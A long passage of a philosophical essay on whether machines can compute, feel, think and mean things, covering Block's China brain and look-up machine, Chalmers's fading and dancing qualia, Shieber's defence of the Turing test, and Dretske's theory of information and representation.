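A mechanism in this sense has organised parts with functions, as the digestive system does. It computes if its function is to process states by a rule that depends on differences between parts of those states, such as the order of digits, and not on what the states are made of. No part of an ordinary rock has such a function. This account also allows for mistakes, since a faulty calculator that prints 5 when someone adds 2 and 2 has failed to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on a purely causal account, the calculator has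 successfully computed something else.

Piccinini and Neal Anderson proposed a further test in 2024. If several physical states count as the same computational state, knowing which physical state the system is in should not tell us more about the course of the computation than knowing its computational state does. Our rock fails this test because we can tell from a temperature of 13 degrees that it is in A for the second time, which we couldn't tell from knowing only that it is in A.

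Piccinini's account also suggests an answer to Searle's question about who uses the brain. Searle says that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone calls them pumps. If parts of the brain have functions as objectively as hearts do, and some of those functions are computational, then the brain can compute without a user. But this answer requires an account of functions that doesn't depend on observers. The boundary between systems that compute and systems that don't may not be sharp either. In a comment on Piccinini's *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Eric Thomson wondered whether even simple enzymes might count as computing.

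Defenders of strong AI need "the right program" to name a condition that some systems meet and others don't, whatever anyone thinks of them. They don't need to settle whether enzymes compute. The phrase names such a condition if they specify the inputs and outputs, the components, and how each component affects the others. If they specify only a sequence of states, the rock meets the condition too. Searle's second argument therefore doesn't refute strong AI, but it shows that supporters must describe the right program in some detail. Chalmers thinks that giving this description is the easy part, and that it will be harder to show that a system has a mind because it meets the description.

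## Does the right functional organisation suffice for a mind?

A theory of implementation may show which systems share a person's functional organisation, but not whether those systems have minds. In "Troubles with Functionalism", Block describes a robot with a crowd of little men in its head and a nation that does the work of a brain. Both would share a person's functional organisation, but he doubts that either would feel anything.

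### Common sense or science

Functionalists define a mental state by its place in a psychological theory, so they have to say which theory. Some, including Lewis and David Armstrong, use common-sense platitudes about the mind, such as that injuries hurt and that people in pain wince. They tend to see their definitions as spelling out what words like "pain" mean. Others, including Fodor and Putnam, leave it to scientific psychology to find the theory, and treat the claim that pain is a functional state as a hypothesis. Block calls their view psychofunctionalism.

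Block thinks common sense gives poor definitions of mental states. Wine drinkers recognise the taste of tannin at once, but there are no platitudes about its causes or effects. If there are no platitudes about either of two different sensations, a commonsense functionalist has to count them as one.

Block also imagines a future in which surgeons remove people's brains for cleaning and keep them connected to their bodies by radio. An accident destroys one patient's body during the cleaning, and the surgeons connect his brain to new sense organs but to nothing it can move. He could presumably still be in pain, even though he could not wince. A psychofunctionalist can account for this case by counting the impulses in his nerves as outputs, but a common-sense functionalist can count only outward behaviour, such as movements of the limbs and face.

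### A billion people and one body

Block's robot looks just like you from the outside, but its head contains a group of little men. The nerves from its sense organs lead to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons there controls the nerves that move its body. A card on the wall shows the robot's current state. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to M if the card shows G and light 17 comes on. Each of the others has a task of the same kind. Together they run a machine table that describes you, with one man for each square, just as the drinks machine would need four men for its four squares. The robot therefore does whatever you would do, although none of the men has to be clever.

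Block then supposes that the government of China converts to functionalism and agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. He chose China because he guessed that its billion inhabitants might be enough. Each citizen gets a two-way radio and does the job of one little man. Satellites display the current state where everyone can see it, and the radios connect the population to an artificial body.

An hour is long enough for the system to have the functional organisation, because that depends on what the system would do as well as on what it does. You can be disposed to react to the *Reader's Digest* in your own way without spending a week reading it. A flood on the Yangtze would ruin the simulation and would not affect you in the same way, but this doesn't show that the simulation lacked the organisation, just as a computer's vulnerability to a bomb doesn't show that it was never running its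 program. Block, like Maudlin, does not think that slowness would stop such a system from having a mind.

The argument that he builds on these cases, the absent qualia argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. If functionalism is true, any system in the functional state that it identifies with pain feels pain.
2. The nation and its artificial body could be in that state.
3. There is reason to doubt that they would feel anything.
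4. So there is reason to doubt that functionalism is true.

Block admits that intuitions like the one behind the third premise are often wrong, as when people found it obvious that the earth does not move. He also admits that a lump of quivering grey matter seems no better suited to having feelings than a group of little men. But we each know that we have a brain and feelings, so we know that brains can have feelings, however odd that seems, but we have no such knowledge about the nation. Its screams and winces are poor evidence of pain, because its designers set out to copy ours, which explains the behaviour whether or not the nation feels anything.

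Block admits that he can't decide whether he would still know that he had feelings if an X-ray showed thousands of trained fleas running the machine table in his own head. But he thinks the question proves nothing against him. He compares it to asking someone who doubts God's existence how he would react to discovering that he was God.

Intuition alone is weak evidence, so Block adds the principle that we should not accept a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence, we have no independent reason to believe the consequence or the doctrine, and we cannot explain the absurdity away. He finds no good reason to believe commonsense functionalism. Its supporters argue that platitudes link each mental state to others, but these links don't show that we can define mental states without mentioning any mental states. For example, someone can define pain as the cause of worry, and worry as the effect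 of pain, without agreeing that pain is simply the cause of something.

Psychofunctionalism is harder to dismiss, because if every psychological theory true of you is also true of the nation, we have an excellent reason to credit the nation with whatever psychology studies. Block doubts that psychology studies qualia, since an experiment on how people distinguish shades of red would have the same results with a system that had the same psychology but felt nothing. He also objects to the assumption that a science must define things by their relations to one another. In the physics of the time, protons and antiprotons had matching places in the theory, so a purely relational definition could not tell them apart, even though they annihilate each other when they meet.

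### Minds with minds inside them

Putnam recognised in 1967 that a swarm of bees might fit a machine table for pain. He ruled out such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the right kind of organisation.

This does not exclude the robot, because its mechanical body has no such organisation. If we rule out anything with a part that has feelings, we exclude pregnant women. Block therefore tries a narrower version, which forbids only parts that have the right organisation and play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation. He answers it with a story about a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some intelligent creatures are smaller than our elementary particles. They build fleets of spaceships about the size of electrons and protons, and fly them in imitation of our particles, so that the fleets behave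 exactly like oxygen and carbon. You settle there unaware of this, breathe the air and eat the plants, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships.

Block thinks you would feel pain just as before. Your neurons would still work by the same electrochemical mechanisms, and a psychologist or neurologist could measure no change. The stipulation implies that you would feel no pain, so it is wrong.

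The story also shows that our doubt about whether the robot feels does not come from the presence of minds inside it. Block suggests that we doubt it because its crew has replaced the mechanisms on which our own minds seem to depend. In a note he concedes that our intuition is less certain about a system in which each of a billion men imitates one neuron instead of one square of a table. That concession weakens his case considerably, because such a system would still be made up of people.

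### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Block calls a theory liberal if it attributes minds to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists had accused behaviourists of liberalism and identity theorists of chauvinism. Block argues that every version of functionalism makes one of these mistakes.

Block uses the nation as an example of liberalism in commonsense functionalism. Psychofunctionalism based on human psychology avoids some of that liberalism, but suppose we meet Martians who read our novels and study our science journals, and psychologists on both planets discover that the two species think by quite different mechanisms. Martians might store many facts that we work out afresh, or know from birth what we have to learn. If mental states are states of human psychology, Martians don't believe or enjoy anything, which is absurd. We might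 one day develop a universal psychology that covers both species, but Block sees no way of knowing whether one is possible.

The same trouble arises for inputs and outputs. Describing them as nerve impulses excludes anything without nerves, and describing them as movements of arms and legs excludes an intelligent creature that is shaped like a snake or communicates by strong magnetic fields. If we avoid this by merely numbering them, any input and output will do. A wealthy sheikh who gained control of Bolivia's economy could then arrange its debts, credits and growth rates so that they affected one another just as his own mental states do. The economy would be functionally equivalent to him, yet Block takes it as given that no economy has a mind, however it is manipulated.

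No physical description of inputs and outputs seems to fall between these extremes. Suppose burns have left you able to communicate only through electrodes on your scalp, using Morse code, by thinking exciting thoughts for dots and dull ones for dashes. Your brain is then part of your output device. Functionalists say that no single physical description covers the inner states of all minds. If those states can themselves serve as inputs and outputs, no single physical description covers all inputs and outputs either. Block says that functionalists therefore have to show that a suitable description is possible, just as they had demanded one from the identity theorists. He does not claim that this refutes functionalism.

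The philosopher William Lycan defended functionalism by requiring more than a pattern of causes. He took a state's role to be a function in the biologist's sense, a job it does for the organism, as the heart's job is to pump blood. This gives functionalists a reply to the Bolivia example, because the balance of payments does nothing for the economy by standing in for the sheikh's headache. It helps less with the China example, where every citizen has a job and does it for the sake of the whole. Functionalists then have to accept that the nation feels, and explain why we find this so hard to believe. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) objects that philosophers who deny that machines could feel often just report an intuition and only occasionally argue for it. This is true of much of the literature, but Block did look for reasons.

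### Could a perfect duplicate lack feelings?

Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that absent qualia are logically impossible. Suppose a creature has a state that plays the whole role of pain but does not hurt. Part of pain's role is to make us believe that we are in pain, so the creature will believe that it is in pain as firmly as we do when we are. It then seems that whether a state hurts has no influence on what anyone believes, and that we could not know by introspection that our own pains hurt. Since we do know this, Shoemaker concludes that no such creature is possible.

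Block replied in 1980 that the argument is fallacious, because pain may cause the belief that we are in pain in us, even if something else causes that belief in the creature. This answers the claim that feelings would have no effects. It does less to answer the worry about knowledge, because the creature is as sure as I am that it is in pain, and it is wrong. If I know that I am not such a creature, I cannot know it from being sure that I am in pain. Block's indecision about the fleas suggests that he felt this difficulty.

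Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to the picture of a billion people with radios. In 1981 they calculated that a machine table for a human being would need about 10 to the power 30,000,000 little men, while the observable universe contains only about 10 to the power 80 atoms. The eye alone is enough to produce a number of that size. It has over 100 million light-sensitive cells, and if 100 million cells can each be only on or off, they can form 2 to the power 100 million patterns, or roughly 10 to the power 30,000,000. Each pattern is a different input and needs its own square in the table for every state.

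Block could reply, as he does about the nation's slowness, that such a system is possible in principle even if the laws of nature forbid it. But the figure still weakens the third premise. When we judge that the nation would feel nothing, we are judging a billion people with radios, who could not have your functional organisation in this form, and nobody can picture the far larger system that could. The number is so large because a machine table treats each input and each state as a unit with no parts. If one person did the work of one neuron, about 100 billion people would be enough, but Block admits that intuition falters in that case.

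### Fading and dancing qualia

We could turn a real brain into an arrangement of this kind by small steps. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses these steps to argue that systems with the same organisation have the same experiences, provided we describe the organisation finely enough to determine how they are disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is fine enough for a brain.

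To argue that the right functional organisation suffices for experience, Chalmers first supposes that it doesn't, and that a silicon duplicate of you, with a chip for each neuron, feels nothing. Then imagine a series of systems between you and the duplicate, each with slightly more silicon than the last. You and all these systems are at a basketball game, where you see players in bright red and yellow and have a throbbing headache. If the duplicate feels nothing, experience has to end somewhere along the series.

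Your experience might end all at once as chips replace your neurons one by one. A single neuron would then make the difference between a full field of experience and none, and surgeons could turn your experience on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known law of nature has such a discontinuity.

If experience fades instead, some intermediate system, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. Joe sees faint pink where you see bright red, and feels a mild twinge where you feel a headache. But he has your functional organisation, so he still calls the uniforms in front of him vivid and complains about his head. He is conscious, rational and sincere, with no confusion a doctor could detect, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. People do lose experiences gradually as they fall asleep, but their abilities fade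 too, while Joe's stay intact. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience probably does not fade, and that the duplicate is conscious.

In Searle's 1992 version of the case, a patient whose neurons are being replaced by chips realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this new thought, because the remaining neurons work as they did before and nobody supposes that the chips are thinking it.

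Even if this works, your duplicate might see blue where you see red. To exclude that, Chalmers divides the series into ten equal stages. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably while replacing no more than a tenth of the brain. Suppose surgeons build the silicon circuit for that stage and install it in your head beside the neurons that do the same work, with a switch between the two. When they flip the switch, the apple in front of you looks blue instead of red, and when they flip it back, it looks red again. Your qualia "dance", but you notice nothing, because both circuits affect the rest of your brain in the same way.

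The argument also counts against absent qualia, since the switch could make your experience change from vivid to faint. Surgeons could replace neurons with tiny people instead of chips, producing something very like Block's nation. Chalmers accepts that this system too would be conscious.

Chalmers does not claim to have proved this. He allows that fading and dancing qualia may be logically possible, and argues only that they don't occur in a world with our laws of nature. The argument also fails to rule out a few cases, such as very slight differences in colour experience. How persuasive it is depends on how absurd we find the idea that Joe could be wrong about his own experiences without noticing. Noticing and judging are parts of his functional organisation, so anyone who thinks that feelings depend on something else should expect him to make this mistake. We do find that rational people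 are usually right about their experiences, but we have only checked people whose brains are made of neurons. Block had already asked in 1978 why a correlation between feelings and mental processes in us should hold in a system run by little men.

Chalmers's further point is harder to answer. The molecules in our neurons are constantly replaced while the neurons go on doing the same work. If feelings depend on what carries out that work, ours might be changing now without our noticing. An opponent can reply that feelings depend only on certain physical features, and that these stay the same, as a magnet stays magnetic when one iron atom is exchanged for another. But the opponent then has to say which features they are.

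### Only meat machines?

In 1978 Block thought it reasonable to suppose that qualia depend on the physiology or chemistry of our information processing. He returned to the idea in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025), which distinguishes a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the mechanism that carries it out. Fragility, for instance, is the disposition to break when struck, and its realiser in a window pane is the way the molecules hold together. Someone who attributes consciousness to a computer because it performs the right computations assumes that only the role matters.

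According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a critical blog post from October 2025, Block's candidates for what consciousness might require come from the chemical side of the brain's electrochemical signalling. Chemical synapses allow one neuron to inhibit another, but he concedes that some electrical synapses do this too. He also considers learning, which depends on chemical synapses in animal brains. A realiser may itself compute something, but he argues that if we keep looking at smaller mechanisms, we will eventually reach one that doesn't. He doesn't claim to know that biology is necessary, but he thinks that if it is, we need a breakthrough to understand why. He adds that theories based on computation tend to favour consciousness in AI over consciousness in insects, and that theories based on biological mechanisms may do the reverse.

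The blog post objects that Block has not found a mechanism. A chemical affects behaviour only by affecting which neurons fire, and something else could presumably affect them in the same way. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* likewise finds it unclear which property biological naturalists think computers lack, and why it should matter. Block can reply that he is proposing a line of research and that ignorance of the mechanism is not evidence against it. But his position is then much the same as it was in 1978, a reasonable doubt about functionalism without a rival theory to replace it.

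### Beliefs in a nation

Block is arguing here about consciousness, whereas Searle used the brain's causal powers to explain both consciousness and understanding. A machine with no feelings could still have beliefs, unless beliefs require feeling.

Block is much closer to the functionalists on beliefs. He first says we should doubt whether the nation has any mental states at all, "especially" qualia. But he thinks there is good reason to credit some mental states to a system that has the whole of human psychology. Suppose psychologists find that remembering something is storing a sentence-like object that expresses it. If one of the little men stores such an object, we may have reason to say that the system remembers.

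Block also points out that beliefs are hard to invert. It seems possible that two people with the same functional organisation see different colours when they look at grass. But if one believes the bank is open and the café shut, and the other believes the reverse, they will walk to different places when they want cash. It is hard to imagine a difference in belief that could never affect anyone's reasoning or behaviour.

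Block gives one possible exception. A man who lives in the far north, and has no fixed opinions about the colour of grass, unknowingly acquires lenses that swap red and green. Shown a green patch, he believes that it is red and says so. Then he mixes up the words "red" and "green". He now calls green patches "green", like everyone else, and his functional organisation is normal, but Block thinks that he still believes they are red. If so, two people can be functionally alike and have incompatible beliefs. Block presumes that this happens only with beliefs tied to felt qualities, so the exception would not extend to beliefs such as that the bank is open.

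Doubts about feeling may also spread to belief. If the nation copies you while you have a headache, it will be in the state that functionalists identify with believing that one has a headache. Block answers that the nation does believe this and is wrong. Someone who holds that nobody can be wrong about having a headache would have to deny that the nation has the belief, and on that view functional organisation would not be enough for that belief either.

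Block later defended a form of conceptual-role semantics in "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986). On this theory, a thought's content depends on two factors. One is the thought's role in perception, reasoning and decision. The other is its relation to things outside the head, which helps determine what it refers to and whether it is true. The theory is also meant to explain how a mind's own symbols can have meaning that, unlike the meaning of words on paper, does not come from a user. If it is right, the way a system handles its symbols can help give them meaning, which Searle denied.

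The nation seems to meet both conditions. When a dog runs up to the artificial body, signals go out by radio, some citizens do their jobs, and the body steps back and says "Down!" The state that passes between them plays the same role in the nation as your belief about the dog plays in you, and a dog caused it. The citizens need not know that there is a dog, just as your neurons don't. Anyone who denies that this state is about the dog needs a reason other than the absence of feeling, and there is none in Block's example. Block's theory does require something inside the system to play the roles, so saying the right words at the right time is not enough. A machine that merely looked up its answers, like one he described in 1981, could talk sensibly about dogs without meeting that requirement.

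## Does intelligent conversation prove intelligence?

By the 1970s most philosophers had given up behaviourist definitions of pain and belief, partly because people can pretend. A behaviourist definition of intelligence seemed more promising. Someone who feels fine can act as if he were in pain, but it is hard to see how anything without intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

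### Improving the test before attacking it

Block first repairs the Turing test so that he can attack the best version of it. An unintelligent machine could pass the test by luck, and an intelligent one could fail because of a blown fuse, so being intelligent can't be the same as passing. The test also depends too much on the judge, who may be prejudiced against machines or easily fooled. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

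Block therefore drops the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, which is a large concession. He also lets them talk about capacities instead of dispositions. A paralysed woman and a man who finds it useful to seem stupid are not disposed to answer questions, but both have the capacity to answer them. Conversational intelligence then becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. An intelligent system must therefore be able to answer questions that nobody happened to ask, as well as those it was asked.

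### The look-up machine

Block imagines a large, well-funded team of programmers writing out every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite because there are only so many words and people can type only so fast. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

The machine that uses this list is very simple. If the interrogator types "Do you like dogs?", it finds the stored conversations that begin with those words, picks one at random and types its second line, which might be "Only small ones." If the interrogator then types "Why?", the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. In a version that needs less storage, the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree and store one reply to each remark.

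This machine has the capacity that the improved definition requires, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Philosophers often call the machine Blockhead. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) uses that name for the argument, which it summarises as the worry that the machine may have just memorised its behaviour.

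The tree would be enormous. If there were only 10,000 sensible ways to continue the conversation at each of 20 turns, there would be 100 million branches after two turns and 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, after 20, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. These illustrative numbers are far too low for English. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

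### Why functionalists can agree

Block is arguing against behaviourism. Functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so they can agree that the machine is unintelligent. When you say you like small dogs, your answer comes from memories and preferences that also affect what you say about cats and whether you cross the road to avoid an Alsatian. A line in the machine's list has no effect except to be typed when its turn comes. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson use Block's example in a textbook against "input-output functionalism", which attributes a mind to anything with the right behaviour.

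Not every functionalist can give this answer. The machine's place in its tree amounts to a complete record of what the interrogator has typed, and Chalmers showed that a device with such a record can count as running the table of a quite different machine with the same inputs and outputs. So if the look-up machine gives exactly the replies Aunt Bertha would give, we could match each place in the tree with the state she would have reached. A functionalist who treats each state as a single unit, as in Putnam's machine tables, may have to say that the machine shares her organisation for the hour. To exclude the machine, functionalists need states with parts, such as separate beliefs and desires that combine to produce a reply.

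Block's example deprives functionalists of one argument. If a friend's head turned out to contain a crowd of little men, some functionalists would say that his insides don't matter, since he behaves as he always did. If Block is right about the look-up machine, they need to show that the crowd is organised in the right way.

### Objections to the machine

The most obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block replies that behaviourists were defining intelligence, so a counterexample needs only to be logically possible. This is a good reply if the target is a definition, but Turing may not have been offering one. McDermott reports that Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the test thinks. A machine that could not exist in the actual world is not a counterexample to that claim.

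Another objection is that if the look-up machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers, so does the intelligence of every intelligent machine. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be using its own intelligence, even though programmers gave it those methods. But when the look-up machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of for that very conversation.

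Block's argument rests on how little the machine does with what it stores, not on the programmers' role. In a note, he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers.

A critic might also say that we would call the machine intelligent if we met it, and that Block is giving the word a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as evidence of his talent, without changing what "intelligent" means. Block also doesn't require all minds to work like ours. He counts his Martians as intelligent, and he excludes the look-up machine because its processing isn't rich enough. He admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is,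 but we can reject a definition without having a better one, as we would if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive.

Some critics would give the test no fixed length, so that no finite list would be long enough. Block points out that people would also fail an endless test, because they die. A behaviourist could reply that people would go on answering sensibly if they had unlimited memory and never got bored. But he then has to distinguish memory and motivation from the mechanisms that handle language, so he is no longer defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

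A behaviourist could also deny that the machine's behaviour is good enough. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, is the reason it lacks intelligence. One could ask for more than typing, but Block thinks programmers could in principle meet that demand too. If a robot's eyes delivered pictures made of black and white dots, it could receive only a finite number of different series of pictures in an hour, and the programmers could store a movement for each.

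### Where would the table come from?

McDermott thinks people have accepted Block's verdict too quickly, without asking how anyone could make the table. Even with each remark limited to 500 characters, mostly in common words, he estimates that the interrogator could type 10^367 different things at each turn. With about 50 exchanges, the total passes 10^17,000. Block had suggested that a smaller tree might do if the programmers added some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how to shrink the tree much without solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence, and a program that solved those would no longer be trivial.

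McDermott also argues that the machine would be disqualified if people wrote its replies. If an actor typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, nobody would credit the computer with them. Suppose instead that a crowd of actors records a reply to every possible remark just before the interrogator types one, and that other crowds work two remarks ahead, then three, until the recordings cover the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the interrogator stops talking to the actors. On his view, the finished table is a telephone line to the actors with a long delay, and has no more capacity of its own than a telephone.

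But two things can differ without a sharp boundary between them. A telephone goes silent if the person at the other end dies, whereas the table would work just as well after everyone who wrote it had died. Block can also point to the machine that arose by accident. Nobody wrote its answers, so a person talking to it can't be talking to its authors.

McDermott's other, more interesting proposal starts with a program that cognitive scientists write to model Aunt Bertha's mind, perhaps without her feelings. Programmers often speed up software by computing some of its results in advance. A computer with unlimited time and storage could work out the model's reply to every possible opening remark, then to every possible second remark, and so on for an hour of conversation. In the end, only the table of replies would remain. The model's behaviour stays the same at each step, and McDermott sees no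 step at which an intelligent program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that we should credit the table with whatever mental states we credit to the model.

The argument resembles Chalmers's replacement of neurons by chips, except that McDermott's procedure removes the functional organisation, which Chalmers keeps the same throughout. If the interrogator says that his name is Pradeep, the model stores the name once and uses it whenever a reply requires it. In the table, "Pradeep" appears in a huge number of separate entries, and no single stored belief explains them all. McDermott accepts that the model's store of beliefs disappears. He thinks that the beliefs survive as a vast set of dispositions to type one thing or another, but a functionalist has no reason to accept that they do.

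The computer also has to run the model through every possible conversation to find out what the model would say. McDermott calls the procedure mindless, but if running the model involves thinking, the thinking happens while the computer is making the table. The finished machine only plays back the results, much as it would play back the actors.

### What a good conversation is evidence of

Block's machine shows at most that sensible conversation is not the same as intelligence. Conversation could still be good evidence of intelligence. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible but argues that repeated tests could rule it out in practice.

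He compares the judge to someone who throws darts at random at a partly red board. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, probably at least half of the board is red. Likewise, suppose a judge picks conversations at random from all possible ones, and a machine replies sensibly in three-quarters of those she picks. A machine that could cope with fewer than half of all possible conversations would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of doing so well in 100 tests. In 1,000 tests, the chance would be about 1 in 10 to the power 27. The judge would therefore have excellent evidence of a general capacity, even though she had sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations.

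A machine that had this capacity by memorising replies would have to store a large part of the table. Shieber generously estimates that the universe could store 10 to the power 200 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, which doubles the number of possible texts. About 670 characters, or around 140 words, therefore allow 10 to the power 200 possible texts, and take less than a minute to say. If the universe's capacity were larger than this estimate by a factor of 10 to the power 1,000, the judge would still need less than five minutes of conversation to exceed it.

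In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, because information from the far side of a larger machine would not arrive in time. For a machine a mile in radius storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

Dennett had already suggested a definition of intelligence that excludes machines whose search grows explosively with the length of the task. Block replied that this definition gives up behaviourism, since it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block is right, but Shieber's argument shows that we can use behaviour, together with some physics, to tell whether a system meets such a condition. A machine that passes enough tests must work out at least some of its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

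How a machine produces intelligent conversation is a separate question. In 1981 Block doubted that a robot would be thinking if it used a theory of your psychology to calculate what you would say, though Shieber reports that Block later said this doubt went too far. Shieber's calculation does not rule out such a robot, because it would not need a gigantic table. Shieber claims only that Block's argument against the test fails, and allows that another argument might succeed.

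Shieber explains the dispute by comparing intelligence to fluency in Italian and to having a cold. Fluency in Italian is nothing more than being able to speak and follow it well, so nobody can fake it through an hour of perfect conversation. A cold is a hidden cause of coughing, and a child who wants to miss school can cough without having one. If Block is right, intelligence is like the cold. But a doctor can still learn a great deal from a cough, especially if she knows the patient could not have produced it any other way.

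How much we can learn from a conversation also depends on who chose the questions. Someone who knows which topics a program handles well can stick to them and produce an impressive transcript, but readers can infer almost nothing from it about how the program would have answered on other topics. No language model can contain the whole of Block's table, but one might have memorised the answers to a particular set of questions. A judge gets much better evidence by making up unpredictable questions of her own.

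## How can what a state means explain what a system does?

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske raised a problem about the mind using the example of a soprano who shatters a glass by singing a high note. Her words mean something, but the glass would also break if she sang nonsense at the same pitch and volume. Now suppose you go to the kitchen because you believe there is beer in the fridge. Your belief is presumably a state of your brain, and it moves your legs by sending electrical impulses to your muscles. If its electrical and chemical properties alone cause the movement, the fact that it is about beer seems as irrelevant to the movement as the meaning of the soprano's words is to the breaking of the glass.

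Vending machines raise the same worry. A coin is worth money, but the machine responds only to its size, shape and weight, and would give a drink for a worthless metal disc with the same properties. The coin's value depends on facts outside the coin, such as whether people accept it in shops. If externalists are right, what a belief is about also depends on facts outside the believer's head. Dretske thought that many philosophers pictured beliefs as being like coins in this way. If those philosophers are right, a belief's content does no more to explain behaviour than a coin's value does to explain why the machine gives a drink.

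Dretske thought we could reject at the outset any theory that gives a thing's meaning no causal relevance. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes a 1989 paper in which he says he could not see why beliefs and desires would be worth having if they made no causal difference to behaviour.

In an essay quoted in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes, Dretske compares a theory of thought to a recipe. Just as a recipe for cake can't list cake as an ingredient, a recipe for thought can't list thoughts, including those of someone who interprets the system from outside. According to the notes, Dretske accepted Searle's verdict on the Chinese Room and asked what we would have to add to symbols and rules to get original intentionality. Under his rule about ingredients, he had to add something that exists whether or not anyone interprets it.

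### Information

Dretske started with information. In his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of a book he had published two years earlier, he defines it in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that something, s, is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The receiver's knowledge can affect what information a signal carries. If a chess player knows that a knight could have moved to only two squares, the news that it isn't on one of them carries the information that it is on the other. Someone who doesn't know this learns only that the knight isn't on the first square.

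A probability of 1 is a very high standard, but a lower one would cause problems. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that a coat is red and 0.91 probable that it is woollen. If the two are independent, the probability that it is both is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry each piece of information but not the two together. Information could also disappear along a chain of copies, even if no single copy lost any. A lower standard would also break the link between information and knowledge. If you draw a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, although the probability is 0.94.

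One objection is that nothing in the real world meets this standard, because the gauge's spring might break. Dretske answers that some possibilities don't count. We call a refrigerator empty although it contains dust and air, and we likewise take the spring's stability for granted when we ask what the gauge indicates. He admits that deciding what to take for granted is partly pragmatic. This is awkward for his view that information exists without interpreters, though he can reply that whether the spring is stable does not depend on us.

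Information already has a trace of intentionality. Suppose every ball in a room happens to be plastic. Your eyes may carry the information that one of them is round without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the signal depends on the ball's shape, not its material. A thought can also be about a thing's shape and not its material. But Dretske finds this trace in thermometers and voltmeters too, which he does not think have beliefs.

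### How a state can be wrong

A gauge cannot carry the information that there is petrol in an empty tank, because there is no such information. In his later work, Dretske usually writes of "indicating" rather than carrying information. A thick fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, reports that Dretske still required what is indicated to have a probability of 1 given the indicator and certain fixed background conditions, so an indication cannot be false either. Since beliefs are often false, a belief can't simply be an indicator.

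Dretske calls a state a representation if it has the function of indicating something. Blue ink on a map, for example, has the function of carrying information about water. A thing can have a function and fail to perform it, so a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place even if the map-maker made a mistake and there is only a car park there.

Nobody assigns jobs to neurons the way people gave blue ink its job. In his 1981 theory, Dretske held that neural structures get their jobs through learning. For example, a teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until a structure in her brain responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief, because the aeroplane has activated a structure whose job is to carry information about birds.

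Water always contains oxygen, so a child who learns to recognise water has also responded only to things that contain oxygen. Dretske denies that she has learned the concept of oxygen, because she will not respond to rust or air, which also contain it. Her concept depends on which properties of the samples caused her responses.

This gives a state content that can be false, but it doesn't yet solve the soprano problem. In the *Précis*, Dretske describes a friend who announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. Dretske says that if this pattern causes you to believe that your friend has arrived, the information that he has arrived causes your belief, because the pattern is what carries the information. The noise may also frighten a fly, but any loud knocking would have done that. But a stranger who happened to knock in the same way would produce the same belief. At the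 moment of knocking, the pattern alone seems to cause the belief, whatever it indicates.

### Two kinds of cause

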